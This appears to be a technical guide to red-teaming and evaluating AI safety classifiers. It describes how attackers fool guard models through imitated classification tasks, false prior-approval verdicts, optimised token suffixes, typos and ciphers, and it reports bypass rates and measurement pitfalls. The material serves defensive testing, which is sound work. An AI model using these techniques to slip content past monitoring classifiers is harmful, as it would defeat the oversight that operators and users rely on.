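# Testing and hardening reasoning-based safety classifiers against adversarial attack

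## What a reasoning-based safety classifier does, and which text an attacker can write

A safety classifier, also called a guard or guardrail model, judges whether a piece of text breaks a set of rules. Companies that run chatbots, forums or shops use one alongside their main system to screen what users write, what a language model answers, or both. Most safety classifiers return only a label or a number. A reasoning-based safety classifier first writes a chain of thought, which is intermediate reasoning in ordinary language, and then gives its verdict. The people whose text it reviews often have a stake in the verdict, and some will try to change it.

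### One forum post, from input to decision

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) mentions a video game forum that wants to classify posts about cheating. Suppose the forum's moderators write a short policy that labels a post 1, for a violation, if it offers cheats or explains how to use them, and 0 if it complains about cheaters or asks how to report them. A member then writes that she lost three matches to an opponent who could see through walls, and asks where to report him.

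The forum's software sends the policy and the post to the classifier. In its chain of thought, the classifier might reason that the post describes a cheat, but that the writer was a victim of it, gives no instructions and wants to report it, so the rule on complaints applies. It returns 0 and the software publishes the post. If it had returned 1, the software might have hidden the post, queued it for a moderator or ranked it lower. OpenAI leaves that choice to developers, who decide "how, if at all" to use the classifier's conclusions.

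In this example, the classifier receives the policy as trusted input from the developer and the content, here the post, as untrusted input. It outputs a chain of thought and a verdict, and ordinary software outside the model carries out the action that follows.

### Three designs

In the oldest design, the categories are fixed. Developers collect thousands of examples, label them under set rules, and train a model to reproduce the labels. OpenAI points out that such a classifier is never given the policy and instead infers a boundary from what the unsafe examples have in common. It can be fast, cheap to run and accurate, but changing the rules requires new labels and retraining. Llama Guard and WildGuard, two widely used open models, come with fixed categories that would be of little use to a forum trying to detect posts about cheating at games.

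A newer design takes the policy as input. *Shieldstral* (Calvi, Sooriyarachchi, Pistilli and colleagues, 2026) describes a 3-billion-parameter model that reads the content together with a yes/no question, such as whether the text promotes violence, and writes no reasoning. An operator changes the rule by changing the question. The software takes the raw values a and b that the model assigns to "yes" and "no", computes a score, s = exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b)), and flags the content when s exceeds 0.5.

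gpt-oss-safeguard takes a policy and also reasons. OpenAI released it in October 2025 in two sizes, 20 and 120 billion parameters, with weights that anyone can download. According to OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard*, the developer puts the policy in the system message, the slot for trusted instructions, and the content in the user message. The guide recommends a policy with four parts (instructions, definitions, criteria for violating and permitted content, and examples near the boundary) and suggests 400 to 600 tokens as the best length, a token being a word or fragment of a word. The model returns its reasoning in one channel and its verdict in another, in whatever format the policy prescribes: a bare 0 or 1, a rule number, or a label with a short rationale.

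OpenAI recommends this design where harms change quickly, where the domain is nuanced, or where a developer has too few examples to train a dedicated classifier. But it says that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can outperform gpt-oss-safeguard. In OpenAI's own test, which applied several policies to each item at once, the larger gpt-oss-safeguard model was correct on every policy for only 46.3% of items. Because the model is slow and expensive to run, OpenAI first uses small, fast classifiers to select the content that its internal equivalent will examine.

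Accepting a policy as input and reasoning are separate properties of a classifier, which makes comparisons between finished products hard to interpret. On a test of unfamiliar policies, Calvi and colleagues measured an F1 of 94.1% for gpt-oss-safeguard-20b and 91.3% for Shieldstral. (F1 is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of flagged items that are violations, and recall, the share of violations that the classifier flags.) gpt-oss-safeguard-20b reasons, but it also has nearly seven times as many parameters as Shieldstral and received a fuller policy for each category, so the 2.8-point difference could come from any of these.

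### How a classifier learns to reason: GuardReasoner

In *GuardReasoner*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) published a two-stage training recipe. They started with four public datasets of labelled user prompts and model responses. They gave GPT-4o, a general-purpose OpenAI model, each item with its correct labels and asked it to write out the reasoning steps leading from the item to the labels. This produced about 127,000 examples with 460,000 steps. They then trained Llama models of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters to reproduce the reasoning followed by the labels.

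The second stage focuses on hard cases. The researchers sampled several outputs from the trained model for each item and kept the items with both right and wrong outputs. From each they took one correct and one incorrect output, including the reasoning, and applied direct preference optimisation, which raises the probability of a preferred output relative to a rejected one. Items with more wrong outputs were given more weight, within limits of 0.8 to 1.2 times the normal weight.

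Most of the improvement came from the first stage. Average F1 for the 8-billion-parameter model was 83.3% after supervised training on reasoning and 84.0% after the preference stage. Without reasoning, the model scored 67.5% when trained on the same mix of four datasets but 78.9% when trained on only one of them. Mixing the data had therefore hurt the baseline, so the 16-point gap between 67.5% and 83.3% overstates the benefit of reasoning. Reasoning also increased output from 17 to 260 tokens per item, and time per item from 14 to 36 milliseconds.

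GuardReasoner is a reasoning-based classifier, even though it takes no policy from the developer. It always classifies whether the prompt is harmful, whether the response is harmful, and whether the model refused.

### What reasoning gains on clean tests

A fair test of whether reasoning helps a classifier holds everything else constant. Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien (2025), in *Safety Through Reasoning*, trained two classifiers from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the same dataset. One predicted labels directly, while the other learned to write reasoning first, from traces that a larger model, DeepSeek-R1, had produced. They then tested both on public safety benchmarks and on custom policies, some of which contradict ordinary safety rules, for instance by allowing slurs in a game or graphic description in a legal setting.

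*Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (Na, 2026) reports a similar comparison using GuardReasoner's training data and a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, on public benchmarks only.

More recently, Kazemi Rad, Dai and colleagues (2026, *ADAGUARD*) presented a classifier that receives a list of policies with each request and can choose to reason about all of them, none of them, or only those it rates as difficult. They trained it first on examples of all three modes and then by reinforcement learning. In the second stage, they compared the verdict reached with reasoning to one sampled without it. They gave the largest reward when reasoning corrected an error and the heaviest penalty when it introduced one.

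| Comparison | Test | F1 without reasoning | F1 with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sreedhar and colleagues | Public safety benchmarks | 83.2% | 84.1% |
| Sreedhar and colleagues | Custom policies | 84.5% | 87.8% |
| Na | Public safety benchmarks | 81.4% | 81.4% |
| Kazemi Rad and colleagues | Public safety benchmarks | 89.8% | 90.0% |
| Kazemi Rad and colleagues | Policies held out of training | 86.6% | 88.2% |

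Each row compares results with and without reasoning. The studies used different tests, so their results are not comparable with each other. AdaGuard's figures come from one model run in two modes, whereas the other studies trained separate models.

Reasoning therefore improves scores on familiar categories by a point at most. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026), which introduces its own reasoning classifier, also acknowledges that existing ones do not consistently beat classifiers without reasoning. Na argues that the chain of reasoning mostly justifies a verdict the model has already reached. But he limits this claim to short labelling tasks, and expects reasoning to help where a policy has several steps or rules that combine.

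The custom-policy results fit that expectation. Nearly all of the gain that Sreedhar and colleagues found on custom policies came from the benchmark whose policies conflict with usual safety rules, where F1 rose from 81.8% to 88.2%. On the other benchmark, whose categories overlapped with the training data, F1 rose by half a point. Cutting the reasoning to a single sentence left results on the safety benchmarks unchanged but removed most of the gain on custom policies. In AdaGuard, reasoning raised F1 on difficult pairs of content and policy by 7 to 9 points before the reinforcement stage and barely changed it on easy ones.

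Part of the benefit may come from training on reasoning, even if the classifier writes none when in use. Sreedhar and colleagues also trained a model on a mix of examples, half with reasoning and half without. With reasoning switched off, it scored 84.7% on the safety benchmarks, compared with 83.2% for the model trained without any reasoning. On custom policies, switching reasoning on still raised the score by a little over a point.

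Reasoning also introduces some errors. Late in AdaGuard's training, on the policies it selected for reasoning, reasoning corrected a wrong verdict in about 23% of cases and made a right one wrong in about 17%. More reasoning doesn't reliably help either. In the same study, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b averaged 90.5% at its low reasoning setting and 82.0% at its high one, which took nearly eight times as long. The 94.1% that Calvi and colleagues reported came from the high setting, so the test setup may partly explain the drop.

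None of these figures measures how well the classifier resists attacks aimed at it. Several of the benchmarks contain adversarial prompts, but those prompts are written to get a harmful answer out of a chat model, not to fool a classifier. Liu and colleagues nonetheless take GuardReasoner's larger gains on those benchmarks as a sign of robustness.

### One sequence of tokens, and the role boundaries inside it

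To a person the policy, the post and the reasoning are three documents with three authors. The model receives a single sequence of tokens. Software places the policy first and the content after it, and the model extends the sequence one token at a time, computing each new token from all the tokens before it. Its own reasoning joins the sequence as it appears, and the verdict comes last. With p for the policy, c for the content, r for the chain of thought and y for the verdict, the model's output has the probability

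P(r, y | p, c) = P(r | p, c) × P(y | p, c, r)

The content c appears in both factors, so it can affect the verdict both directly and through the reasoning on which the verdict depends. In a classifier without reasoning, c can affect the verdict only directly. Neither factor guarantees that p takes priority over c.

Role boundaries supply some of what is missing. They are special markers that the software inserts between the developer's text, the user's text and the model's own, so that the model can learn to treat them differently. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) on gpt-oss-safeguard describes how the company trained the model on examples of conflicting messages, so that it follows the system message over the developer's and the developer's over the user's. Because the markers are tokens like the rest of the input, they cannot enforce this order, and how reliably the model follows it depends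 on how well the training worked.

It worked unevenly. In one of OpenAI's tests, the user message tries to make the model produce a phrase that the system message forbids unless a secret condition holds. The 120-billion-parameter model followed the system message in 72.8% of cases and the 20-billion-parameter model in 51.2%, both below the general models from which OpenAI derived them. OpenAI considers this less important for gpt-oss-safeguard because end users are not supposed to talk to it. This reasoning seems to overlook that end users' text still arrives in the classifier's user message every time it judges a post.

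### A classifier is not a chat model that reasons about safety

Those percentages describe how gpt-oss-safeguard behaves in conversation, so they can't be converted into a rate of wrong verdicts. Neither can results from research on chat models that reason about safety before they answer. OpenAI trains its main models to do this, using a method it calls deliberative alignment. The models learn the company's safety policies during training and reason about them when a request comes in.

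A chat model of this kind must follow most user requests. It produces an answer or a refusal, and an attack on it succeeds when the answer contains something harmful. A separate classifier labels text that someone else wrote, and an attack on it succeeds when the label is wrong. The classifier does not need to follow any instructions in that text. A technique that works against one may fail against the other, so an attacker has two different problems to solve when an application uses both.

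### What the attacker can write

On the forum, someone who sells cheats controls only his post. He cannot edit the policy, insert a role marker through the software's normal channels, or write in the classifier's chain of thought. Researchers have studied three ways he could use the post to attack the classifier.

- **Label manipulation:** the attacker adds text to the content so that the verdict changes while the harmful part stays in place.
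- **Policy confusion:** the classifier applies missing, conflicting or false rules instead of the policy that the developer gave it.
- **Reasoning-chain injection:** the attacker supplies text that the model treats as part of its own reasoning.

The categories overlap in practice, since a false rule that the classifier adopts will usually appear in its reasoning and change its label. Policy confusion can also happen without an attacker. OpenAI warns that gpt-oss-safeguard's chains of thought can contain invented material, including language that does not reflect the policy the model was given. Kazemi Rad and colleagues say they have not fully tested AdaGuard on badly specified or deliberately malformed policies. A tester who finds a false rule in a chain of thought therefore has to check whether the classifier makes the same mistake on the content alone before blaming the attacker's text.

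## Choosing the attacker to test against and the numbers to report

The basic measurement compares the classifier's verdict on the content alone with its verdict on the same content plus an attacker's text. The result depends heavily on what the tester allows the attacker to do, which security engineers write down as a threat model. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, define a threat model for attacks on chat models by what counts as success, which harmful goals the test draws from, and the conditions under which the attacker works. They argue that many published comparisons of attack success rates mean little because the rates were measured under different threat models.

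### What the attacker may do

A tester starts by listing the text the attacker controls. The cheat seller on the forum writes his post and may also choose a username and title. The list includes whichever of these the software pastes into the classifier's input. *Fooling LLM Safety Guards into Judging the Wrong Text* (Kanwat, 2026) gives the attacker control of only the content. In other applications, the content might be a retrieved web page or a tool's output.

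The next choice is how much the attacker knows about the policy. Forums usually publish their rules, though perhaps not in the exact words the moderators give the classifier. Kanwat tested attackers who had the exact wording and attackers who had to guess it, and found that keeping the wording secret did not protect Shieldstral. It is safer to assume that the attacker knows the policy.

The seller also learns from each attempt, because he sees whether his post appears. An attacker who sees the score as well can make small changes and keep the ones that lower it. In Kanwat's tests, this kind of search defeated a defence that stopped nearly all fixed attacks. Hiding the score helps less when the weights are public, as they are for gpt-oss-safeguard, because the seller can run his own copy, read its chain of thought and test drafts before posting.

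The number of attempts can matter more than the quality of the attack. If each attempt on an item succeeds independently with probability p, at least one of K attempts succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − p)^K

If a post has an independent 5% chance of getting through on each attempt, it has a 64% chance of getting through at least once in 20 attempts. For a classifier that samples its reasoning, resubmitting an identical post can count as a new attempt, since the chain of thought may differ. A deterministic classifier would return the same verdict, so the seller would have to reword the post. A forum that suspends accounts after a few flagged posts keeps the number of attempts, K, small.

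Chouldechova and colleagues examined a study of chat models that reported an 89% success rate for its own method and 31% for a rival. The new method was given 392 responses per prompt in which to succeed at least once, while the rival was given one. With 392 attempts, a prompt with a 1% chance of success per attempt succeeds at least once 98% of the time. They also took harmful prompts from another study, sent each one unaltered to a Llama 2 chat model 50 times at a high-randomness setting, and got at least one success on 83% of them. The best of the 17 jailbreak methods in that study had scored 88% on the same model, under a slightly different judge. A tester should therefore report the number of attempts per prompt (K) and include resubmitting the unaltered prompt as a baseline.

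The formula applies to each item separately. Putting the average p into it overstates the result when some items are much easier than others, so it is better to run the K attempts and count.

Finally, the tester decides whether the harmful part must stay readable. Kanwat requires the harmful request to remain in the content unedited, which excludes attacks that paraphrase or disguise it. This rule makes sense for the forum, where sellers need buyers to understand their posts. If the content goes on to a language model, the tester may want to allow disguises that the model can decode. Even a readable request may fail at the next stage, for instance because the chat model refuses it, so the attack success rate against the classifier is an upper limit on how often attacks cause harm.

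### Bypass rate and total miss rate

For harmful content, the bypass rate is

b = (items flagged alone but cleared with the attack) / (items flagged alone)

Suppose the forum tests 100 posts that offer cheats. The classifier misses 40 of them without any attack, and it clears 30 of the other 60 when the attack text is added. The bypass rate is 30/60, or 50%. Counting every cleared post would give 70%, but that includes the 40 posts the classifier missed without the attack. If an attacker wants harmless content flagged, such as a rival's posts, the same calculation starts from the harmless items that the classifier cleared without the attack.

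The forum still has 70 cheat offers on its pages. With m for the clean miss rate, the share of harmful items that the classifier clears without an attack,

total miss rate = m + (1 − m) × b

This assumes that items the classifier misses without attack text will also be missed with it. Attack text sometimes makes content look more suspicious, so a careful tester also runs the attack on the missed items.

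For Qwen3Guard 0.6B, a small open classifier from Alibaba, Kanwat reports m = 10.7% and, under the strongest attack, b = 93.4%. The total miss rate is 0.107 + 0.893 × 0.934, or about 94%. Here the bypass rate is close to the total miss rate, but the two can differ more. Under an attack that Kanwat fixed in advance, Google's ShieldGemma 2B had a lower bypass rate than Qwen3Guard, 73.6% compared with 81.7%. But ShieldGemma missed 72.0% of the harmful items without any attack, so its total miss rate was higher, about 93% compared with about 84%.

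Neither rate means much without the false-positive rate, because a classifier that flagged everything would have a total miss rate of zero. In Kanwat's clean test, Qwen3Guard flagged 27.8% of harmless items and ShieldGemma flagged 2.8%, which explains some of the difference in how much they missed.

The tester also has to report how the software gets a verdict from the model's output. On some attacks, gpt-oss-safeguard returned several verdicts for one input. Kanwat counted the item as flagged if any of them was a violation. Reading only the last verdict would have raised the bypass rate of two attacks from about 3% to about 90%. The test should use the same rule as the application.

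### Controls

A high bypass rate doesn't show why the attack worked, or even that it did. Three controls help to separate the causes.

In the no-attack control, the tester reruns the unaltered items. Suppose a classifier flags certain posts 90% of the time, and the tester selects them because it flagged them once. On a second run, it will clear about a tenth of them even without an attack, and without the control the tester would count those as bypasses. Kanwat reduced this problem for gpt-oss-safeguard by switching off random sampling as far as the service allowed and keeping only items flagged in at least two of three calls.

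Harmless filler of the same length as the attack shows what any added text would do. Harmless text after the request cleared 41.2% of the flagged items on Llama Guard 3 1B and 4.3% on Shieldstral. An attack with a 45% bypass rate would therefore be a real finding on Shieldstral but would barely beat filler on Llama Guard 3 1B. The filler needs to match the attack's length because a long attack might work merely by burying the harmful part. Kanwat's attack on Qwen3Guard was about 1,350 characters long, but filler of that length cleared only 4.7%.

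A bare instruction, such as a sentence telling the classifier to disregard what came before, tests whether the classifier obeys instructions in the content it is judging. Such instructions cleared at most 7.0% of flagged items on four of Kanwat's five classifiers and 20.2% on ShieldGemma, whereas text that imitated the classifier's own task cleared over 93% on all five. A defence that only tells the classifier to ignore embedded instructions would therefore probably not help much.

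### Small samples and many attacks

Kanwat reports Wilson intervals, a standard way to show the uncertainty in a percentage from a limited sample. If the attack bypasses the classifier on all n items, the 95% interval runs from n / (n + 3.84) to 100%. If it fails on all of them, the interval runs from 0% to 3.84 / (n + 3.84). Bypassing the classifier on 30 items out of 30 is therefore compatible with a true bypass rate as low as 89%, and 0 out of 20 with a rate as high as 16%.

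Developers most want to publish a result of zero bypasses, and Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how strong that evidence is. If the true bypass rate is 1%, the chance of seeing no bypasses in 299 independent trials is 0.99^299, or just under 5%, so 299 clean results are reasonable evidence that the rate is below 1%. Rarer failures require far more trials. A run of 520 clean results is 0.77 times as likely when the true rate is 1 in 1,000 as when it is 1 in 2,000, so it barely helps distinguish between the two rates. Kaur writes about harmful output from AI models, but the same arithmetic applies to classifiers. It assumes that the trials are independent, and 299 posts made from one template with the name of the game swapped are closer to a single trial.

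A clean result also means little unless the attack would probably have beaten a weak classifier. Kaur illustrates this with hypothetical success rates. If an attack succeeds 90% of the time against a weak system and 10% of the time against a strong one, a single failed attack provides as much evidence as about 4,400 ordinary benchmark prompts would for an error that occurs once in 1,000 prompts. If it succeeds 90% of the time against both, a failed attack gives no evidence about which system the tester has. The tester should therefore first check that the attack beats an undefended classifier, and ideally that it fails against a strong one.

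The opposite mistake is to try many attacks and publish only the best result. Kanwat ran 52 types of attack on each classifier. On the same 300 items, one of the plainer types got past Shieldstral 70.9% of the time and the strongest 99.2%. For Qwen3Guard, the attack chosen before the final test succeeded 81.7% of the time and the best of the 52 succeeded 93.4%. Kanwat publishes both kinds of figure and says that the intervals for the best attacks are not adjusted for picking the maximum.

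Any such maximum is partly luck. If 52 attacks all had a true bypass rate of 50% and each ran on its own 100 items, the highest measured rate would be about 61%. Choosing the attack on one set of items and measuring it on another corrects for this. The strongest attack is still worth reporting, since a real attacker with a copy of the classifier would look for it too, but the report should also give the number of attacks tried and the result for an attack chosen beforehand.

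### A 57-point drop on new prompts

Testers often use prompts from public datasets, which classifiers may have been trained on. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten open classifiers on 1,445 prompts, 1,300 from public datasets and 145 new. Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest overall accuracy at 85.3%, but its accuracy was 91.0% on the public prompts and only 33.8% on the new ones.

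Accuracy is calculated over harmful and harmless prompts together, and about 38% of the public prompts are harmless, compared with 7% of the new ones. A classifier that labels nearly everything harmless will score much higher on the public set for that reason alone. Young's published totals allow a rough correction, assuming each classifier handled harmless prompts equally well in both sets.

| Classifier | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Harmful prompts flagged, public (estimate) | Harmful prompts flagged, new (estimate) |
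|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 91% | 30% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 84% | 38% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 50% | 49% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 22% | 19% |

(Young's list of sources adds up to 100 harmless prompts too many. The estimates use the stated totals of 935 harmful and 510 harmless, which fit the reported accuracies.)

LlamaGuard-3-8B's 26-point drop almost disappears, but Qwen3Guard's doesn't, so something about the new prompts caused it. Young suggests that the public prompts, or close copies of them, were in the training data (contamination), but acknowledges that the study can't prove this.

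Young wrote the new prompts for the study and gave most of them professional pretexts, such as academic research or corporate security testing, whereas the public prompts tend to ask for harmful things outright. This difference suggests another explanation, because any classifier trained on blunt requests might do worse on the new prompts, whether or not it had seen the test set.

Some of the labels are also doubtful. Of the 145 prompts, 135 are labeled harmful. The published examples include a question about which household chemicals never to mix, and a customer's request for a late refund because her grandmother has died. "Safe" seems a fair label for both. A shop might have a rule against the refund, but the general safety classifiers Young tested had no such rule to apply. Young reports very high agreement between annotators, which shows that they applied the same standard, though it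 may not be the one the classifiers were built for. Chouldechova and colleagues found a similar problem in a public set of prompts meant to break OpenAI's rules on political activity, where only one of ten would clearly have led to a violation.

*When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) gives better evidence on unfamiliar data because its researchers trained the classifiers themselves and knew what was in the training data. They used 18 datasets and simple classifiers that take a language model's internal activity as input, and measured AUC, the probability that a random harmful item gets a higher score than a random harmless one. AUC was 8.0 to 16.5 points higher in ordinary cross-validation, where training and test items come from the same datasets, than when a whole dataset was left out of training, because the classifiers had partly learned to recognise the datasets. Performance can therefore drop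 sharply on new prompts even if no test items leaked into training.

Young recommends judging classifiers mainly by how little their performance drops on new prompts. This would be a poor main measure, since random guessing would perform equally well on old and new prompts. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B had the smallest drop and flagged more of the new harmful prompts than Qwen3Guard, but it also flagged about a third of all harmless prompts. Young's study has no bypass rates, because the new prompts have no version without the pretext. A tester who writes new items should keep a version of each without the pretext, and have a second person label the items against the policy the classifier will receive.

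### Results by policy domain and severity

A single average can also hide where a classifier fails. In *POLY-GUARD*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) collected more than 150 real policies from eight domains, such as finance, law and social media, and used language models to write over 100,000 examples that break or follow them. They tested 19 classifiers on these examples and attacked the five best. The attacks added text that claimed the risk categories had changed, set a distracting reasoning task or gave direct instructions. An automated search then improved the wording using feedback from the models. They calculated bypass rates only on items that all five classifiers had flagged without an attack.

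| Classifier | Finance | Law | Human resources | Code generation | Average of all domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 3.6% | 3.8% | 34.7% | 21.3% | 19.8% |
| LLM Guard (using GPT-4o) | 33.2% | 38.8% | 86.4% | 99.0% | 64.5% |
| Aegis Defensive | 42.0% | 55.5% | 68.9% | 43.5% | 67.7% |
| MDJudge 2 | 58.8% | 52.9% | 96.4% | 97.0% | 77.6% |
| Granite Guardian (5B) | 84.2% | 86.3% | 99.3% | 99.0% | 92.8% |

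LLM Guard and Aegis Defensive perform similarly on average, but when they screen generated code under this attack, one is nearly useless and the other is right more than half the time. LLM Guard is better in finance.

WildGuard missed 22.9% of harmful finance items and 36.2% of harmful law items without any attack. Adding the items it missed only under attack brings the total miss rates to about 26% and 39%, so the attack success rates alone make it look much better than it is. These totals may be too low, because the attack was measured only on items that all five classifiers flagged. Those are likely to be the obvious ones, and the attack might succeed more often on the other items WildGuard catches. Neither Kang and colleagues nor Young tested gpt-oss-safeguard or GuardReasoner, so their rates don't carry over to those models.

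How well a classifier resists attack also depends on the severity of the risk. In the part of Poly-Guard based on the EU's AI Act, Kang and colleagues compared practices that the Act prohibits, such as subliminal manipulation, with less strictly regulated risks, such as bias in insurance. All five classifiers resisted attack better on the prohibited practices, where WildGuard's bypass rate was close to zero. Kang and colleagues think that severe cases are clearer and that developers train classifiers less on the others, but they didn't test either explanation. For a company that mainly faces the lesser risks, an average over both groups would overstate how well a classifier resists attack.

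Splitting the results this way takes more items. With ten in a category and no bypasses, the 95% interval still reaches 28%.

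## Testing whether added text changes the verdict

An attack can flip a verdict for several reasons, and each calls for a different repair. Correcting misspellings won't help a classifier that has judged the wrong text. Researchers have measured four causes:

- Altered spelling or encoding: the harmful request reaches the classifier in a form that its training data rarely contained.
- Optimised tokens: a search program finds a short string, usually meaningless to a person, that raises the probability the classifier computes for the safe label.
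- A claimed verdict: the content states that some earlier check has already approved it, so the classifier receives an answer along with the question.
- An imitated task: the content contains what looks like a second classification job with its own harmless text, and the classifier may return a verdict on that text.

Altered spelling changes the harmful part instead of adding text to it, so it is not strictly label manipulation. A tester still has to rule it out before attributing a changed verdict to anything else.

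### Altered spelling and encoding

In *On Guardrail Models' Robustness to Mutations and Adversarial Attacks*, Bassani and Sanchez (2025) of the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested 13 purpose-built classifiers and a general-purpose Mistral model. They ran the Mistral model with two different prompts and counted it as two models, for a total of 15. They used 100 plainly harmful English prompts and 100 harmless ones. They put one typo in each keyword, disguised keywords (for instance by dropping the vowels), encoded whole prompts with ciphers, and rewrote prompts by hand as euphemisms. In separate runs, they added optimised tokens.

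The table shows, for five of the classifiers, the percentage of the 100 harmful prompts that each one missed. A prompt counts as missed in the typo test if the classifier missed it with at least one of the five kinds of typo, and likewise for the six kinds of disguised keyword.

| Classifier | Unaltered | Typos | Disguised keywords | Euphemisms | One optimised token | Four optimised tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
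| Granite Guardian 3 8B | 0% | 2% | 2% | 7% | 32% | 97% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 1% | 20% | 32% | 32% | 54% | 100% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 3% | 44% | 50% | 34% | 44% | 100% |
| MD-Judge | 3% | 47% | 64% | 39% | 78% | 100% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 28% | 48% | 64% | 49% | 61% | 97% |

These are total miss rates, so ShieldGemma's include the 28% of prompts that it missed without any alteration.

Each kind of typo got between 6% and 13% of the prompts past Llama Guard 3 8B, and trying all five got 20% through. If the five kinds had succeeded independently, about 39% would have gotten through. The same prompts must therefore have gotten through with more than one kind of typo, and a sixth kind might add little.

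Granite Guardian looks much stronger than the other classifiers only if harmless prompts are ignored. When Bassani and Sanchez replaced letters with similar-looking characters, Granite Guardian 3 8B flagged 92% of the harmless prompts, compared with 21% for Llama Guard 3 8B. It also flagged every prompt written as Unicode number codes and cleared every prompt in Morse code, whether harmful or harmless. Its verdicts on these prompts depended entirely on the encoding, but a tester who looked only at the miss rate would have given it a perfect score on the Unicode codes and zero on the Morse code.

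How much this matters depends on who reads the content next. On the cheating forum, buyers can read a post with typos but not one in cipher. A language model can often decode both, so the risk is greater if the application passes content to a model. Bassani and Sanchez suggest that cleaning up the input might fix some of the problems with typos.

Bassani and Sanchez also found that a classifier's resistance to a published attack can depend on the attack's exact wording. DeepInception is a jailbreak that wraps a request in layers of fiction. Granite Guardian 3 2B caught all 100 harmful prompts inside the original version. When they reworded the template but kept its logic, the classifier missed 98 of the prompts in at least one of five fictional settings. They suspect that the original, or something close to it, was in the classifier's training data. Testers who download well-known attacks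 should therefore also run reworded copies.

### Optimised tokens

Bassani and Sanchez searched for optimised tokens with an adapted version of GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient), a method first used against chat models. GCG chooses tokens that make a desired output more likely, using the model's gradients, which show how a small change in the input would alter the output. Computing gradients requires the model's weights, which anyone can download for every classifier in the study.

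Adding one token raised the average miss rate over the 15 models from 7% to 44.5%. Two tokens raised it to 78% and four to 96%. A classifier's miss rate with added tokens can include prompts it already missed without them. With one token, ShieldGemma 9B missed 61% of prompts and Llama Guard 3 8B missed 54%, but ShieldGemma had already missed 28% without it. Assuming that prompts missed before stay missed, the token bypassed ShieldGemma on about 46% of the prompts it had caught and Llama Guard on about 54%, so Llama Guard was more vulnerable to the added token.

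Bassani and Sanchez report no comparison with random tokens, which would have helped show whether the misses came from the optimisation or just from adding text. Llama Guard 3 1B missed 44% of prompts with one optimised token, close to the 41.2% it cleared when Kanwat added only harmless filler, although the two tests used different prompts and the filler was longer than one token. Added text alone could hardly explain the results with four optimised tokens, where 14 of the 15 models missed more than 85% of the prompts.

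The search method also affects the result. *SelfGrader* (2026), which proposes a competing detector, used random search, trying changes to the added text without using gradients. Adding the resulting text to jailbreak prompts made them barely more effective against Llama Guard. Because the search was weak, this result is little evidence of how a classifier would hold up against a better one.

Neither gpt-oss-safeguard nor GuardReasoner was among the 15 models. A classifier that reasons first may be harder to attack in this way, because the probability of its verdict depends on which chain of thought it happens to write:

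P(y | p, c) = Σ P(r | p, c) × P(y | p, c, r), summed over all possible chains r

The search can't compute this sum directly and would have to estimate it from samples. The attack would then take more time and compute, but it wouldn't necessarily be less successful.

### Claimed verdicts

Kanwat took 200 harmful items that Shieldstral flags and tested four kinds of claimed verdict on them, including a note of approval from a safety team and a record in the style of a moderation service. Shieldstral then cleared between 6% and 19% of the items, depending on the kind of verdict, compared with 96% when the added text imitated a task.

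A claimed verdict can have more effect on other classifiers and other kinds of content. *Same Attack, Different Judge* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested the same additions on eight systems, including Jev, a commercial classifier that writes no text and returns probabilities for questions the developer sets in advance. None of eight forgeries, several of which claimed an earlier approval, got a harmful chatbot request past Jev. But Jev cleared 19% of the 62 phishing emails it had originally flagged when a false moderation verdict was added, 24% when a false verdict from an earlier checking service was added, and 29% when both were added. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, prompted to act as a classifier, cleared 33% under the combined attack.

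Li and colleagues suggest that Jev does best when it has a definite rule to check, such as whether a request matches a listed hazard. Phishing depends on the combination of sender, links, urgency and tone, so a claimed verdict may count as one more piece of evidence. Consistent with this, Jev cleared only 3% to 5% of emails when the added text claimed authority but gave no opinion on the email. The study did not test this explanation directly.

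In *WARD* (2026), false verdicts also caused large drops in recall among classifiers that screen web pages for AI agents. These verdicts were written in the classifiers' own output format.

Li and colleagues measured the biggest effect when they added a sentence about the email's purpose, calling it a training example. Llama Guard 3 8B then cleared 62% of the 52 phishing emails it had flagged. It gave the same answer every time they resubmitted an unaltered email, so random variation can't explain the change. But the same kind of sentence made Prompt Guard 2, Meta's small detector for injected instructions, flag more injections.

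A changed verdict isn't always a mistake. Li and colleagues took harmful requests and added a sentence asking only why someone might do such a thing. GPT-6 Astra then cleared 56% of the requests it had blocked, and Jev cleared 9%. An explanation of motives may be harmless, in which case Astra classified the message correctly and Jev was too strict. That depends largely on whether a chat model would explain only the motives or also the method, which the study did not measure. Before testing such additions, testers have to decide whether they leave the harmful part in place or turn the message into a different request.

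### A second task inside the content

Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026) describes an input with three parts: an instruction that sets the context and strictness, a yes/no question, and the content to be judged. Plain-text labels separate the parts, but the content can contain similar labels. If it does, the model receives two questions, each with a text to judge.

Kanwat hypothesizes that the classifier performs the last complete task in its input, a failure he calls target rebinding. The classifier returns "safe" because it has judged the harmless text that came with the imitated question, and the application then forwards all of the text, including the harmful request.

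Kanwat wrote down his predictions before running the main test. The test used 100 harmful requests from AdvBench, a public dataset. Shieldstral scored 75 of them above 0.9. Kanwat added various texts after each of these 75 and counted how many scores fell below the threshold of 0.5.

| Text added after the request | Requests cleared |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% |
| Harmless filler of similar length | 0% |
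| Bare instruction to disregard the text above | 0% |
| Imitated content alone | 9% |
| Imitated question and content | 100% |
| Imitated instruction, question and content | 92% |

With 75 requests, the 95% interval is 95% to 100% for the complete imitation and 0% to 5% for the bare instruction. The imitation lowered the median score from 0.986 to 0.016. At a threshold of 0.1, 84% of the requests with the imitation would still have passed, so a stricter threshold would have helped little.

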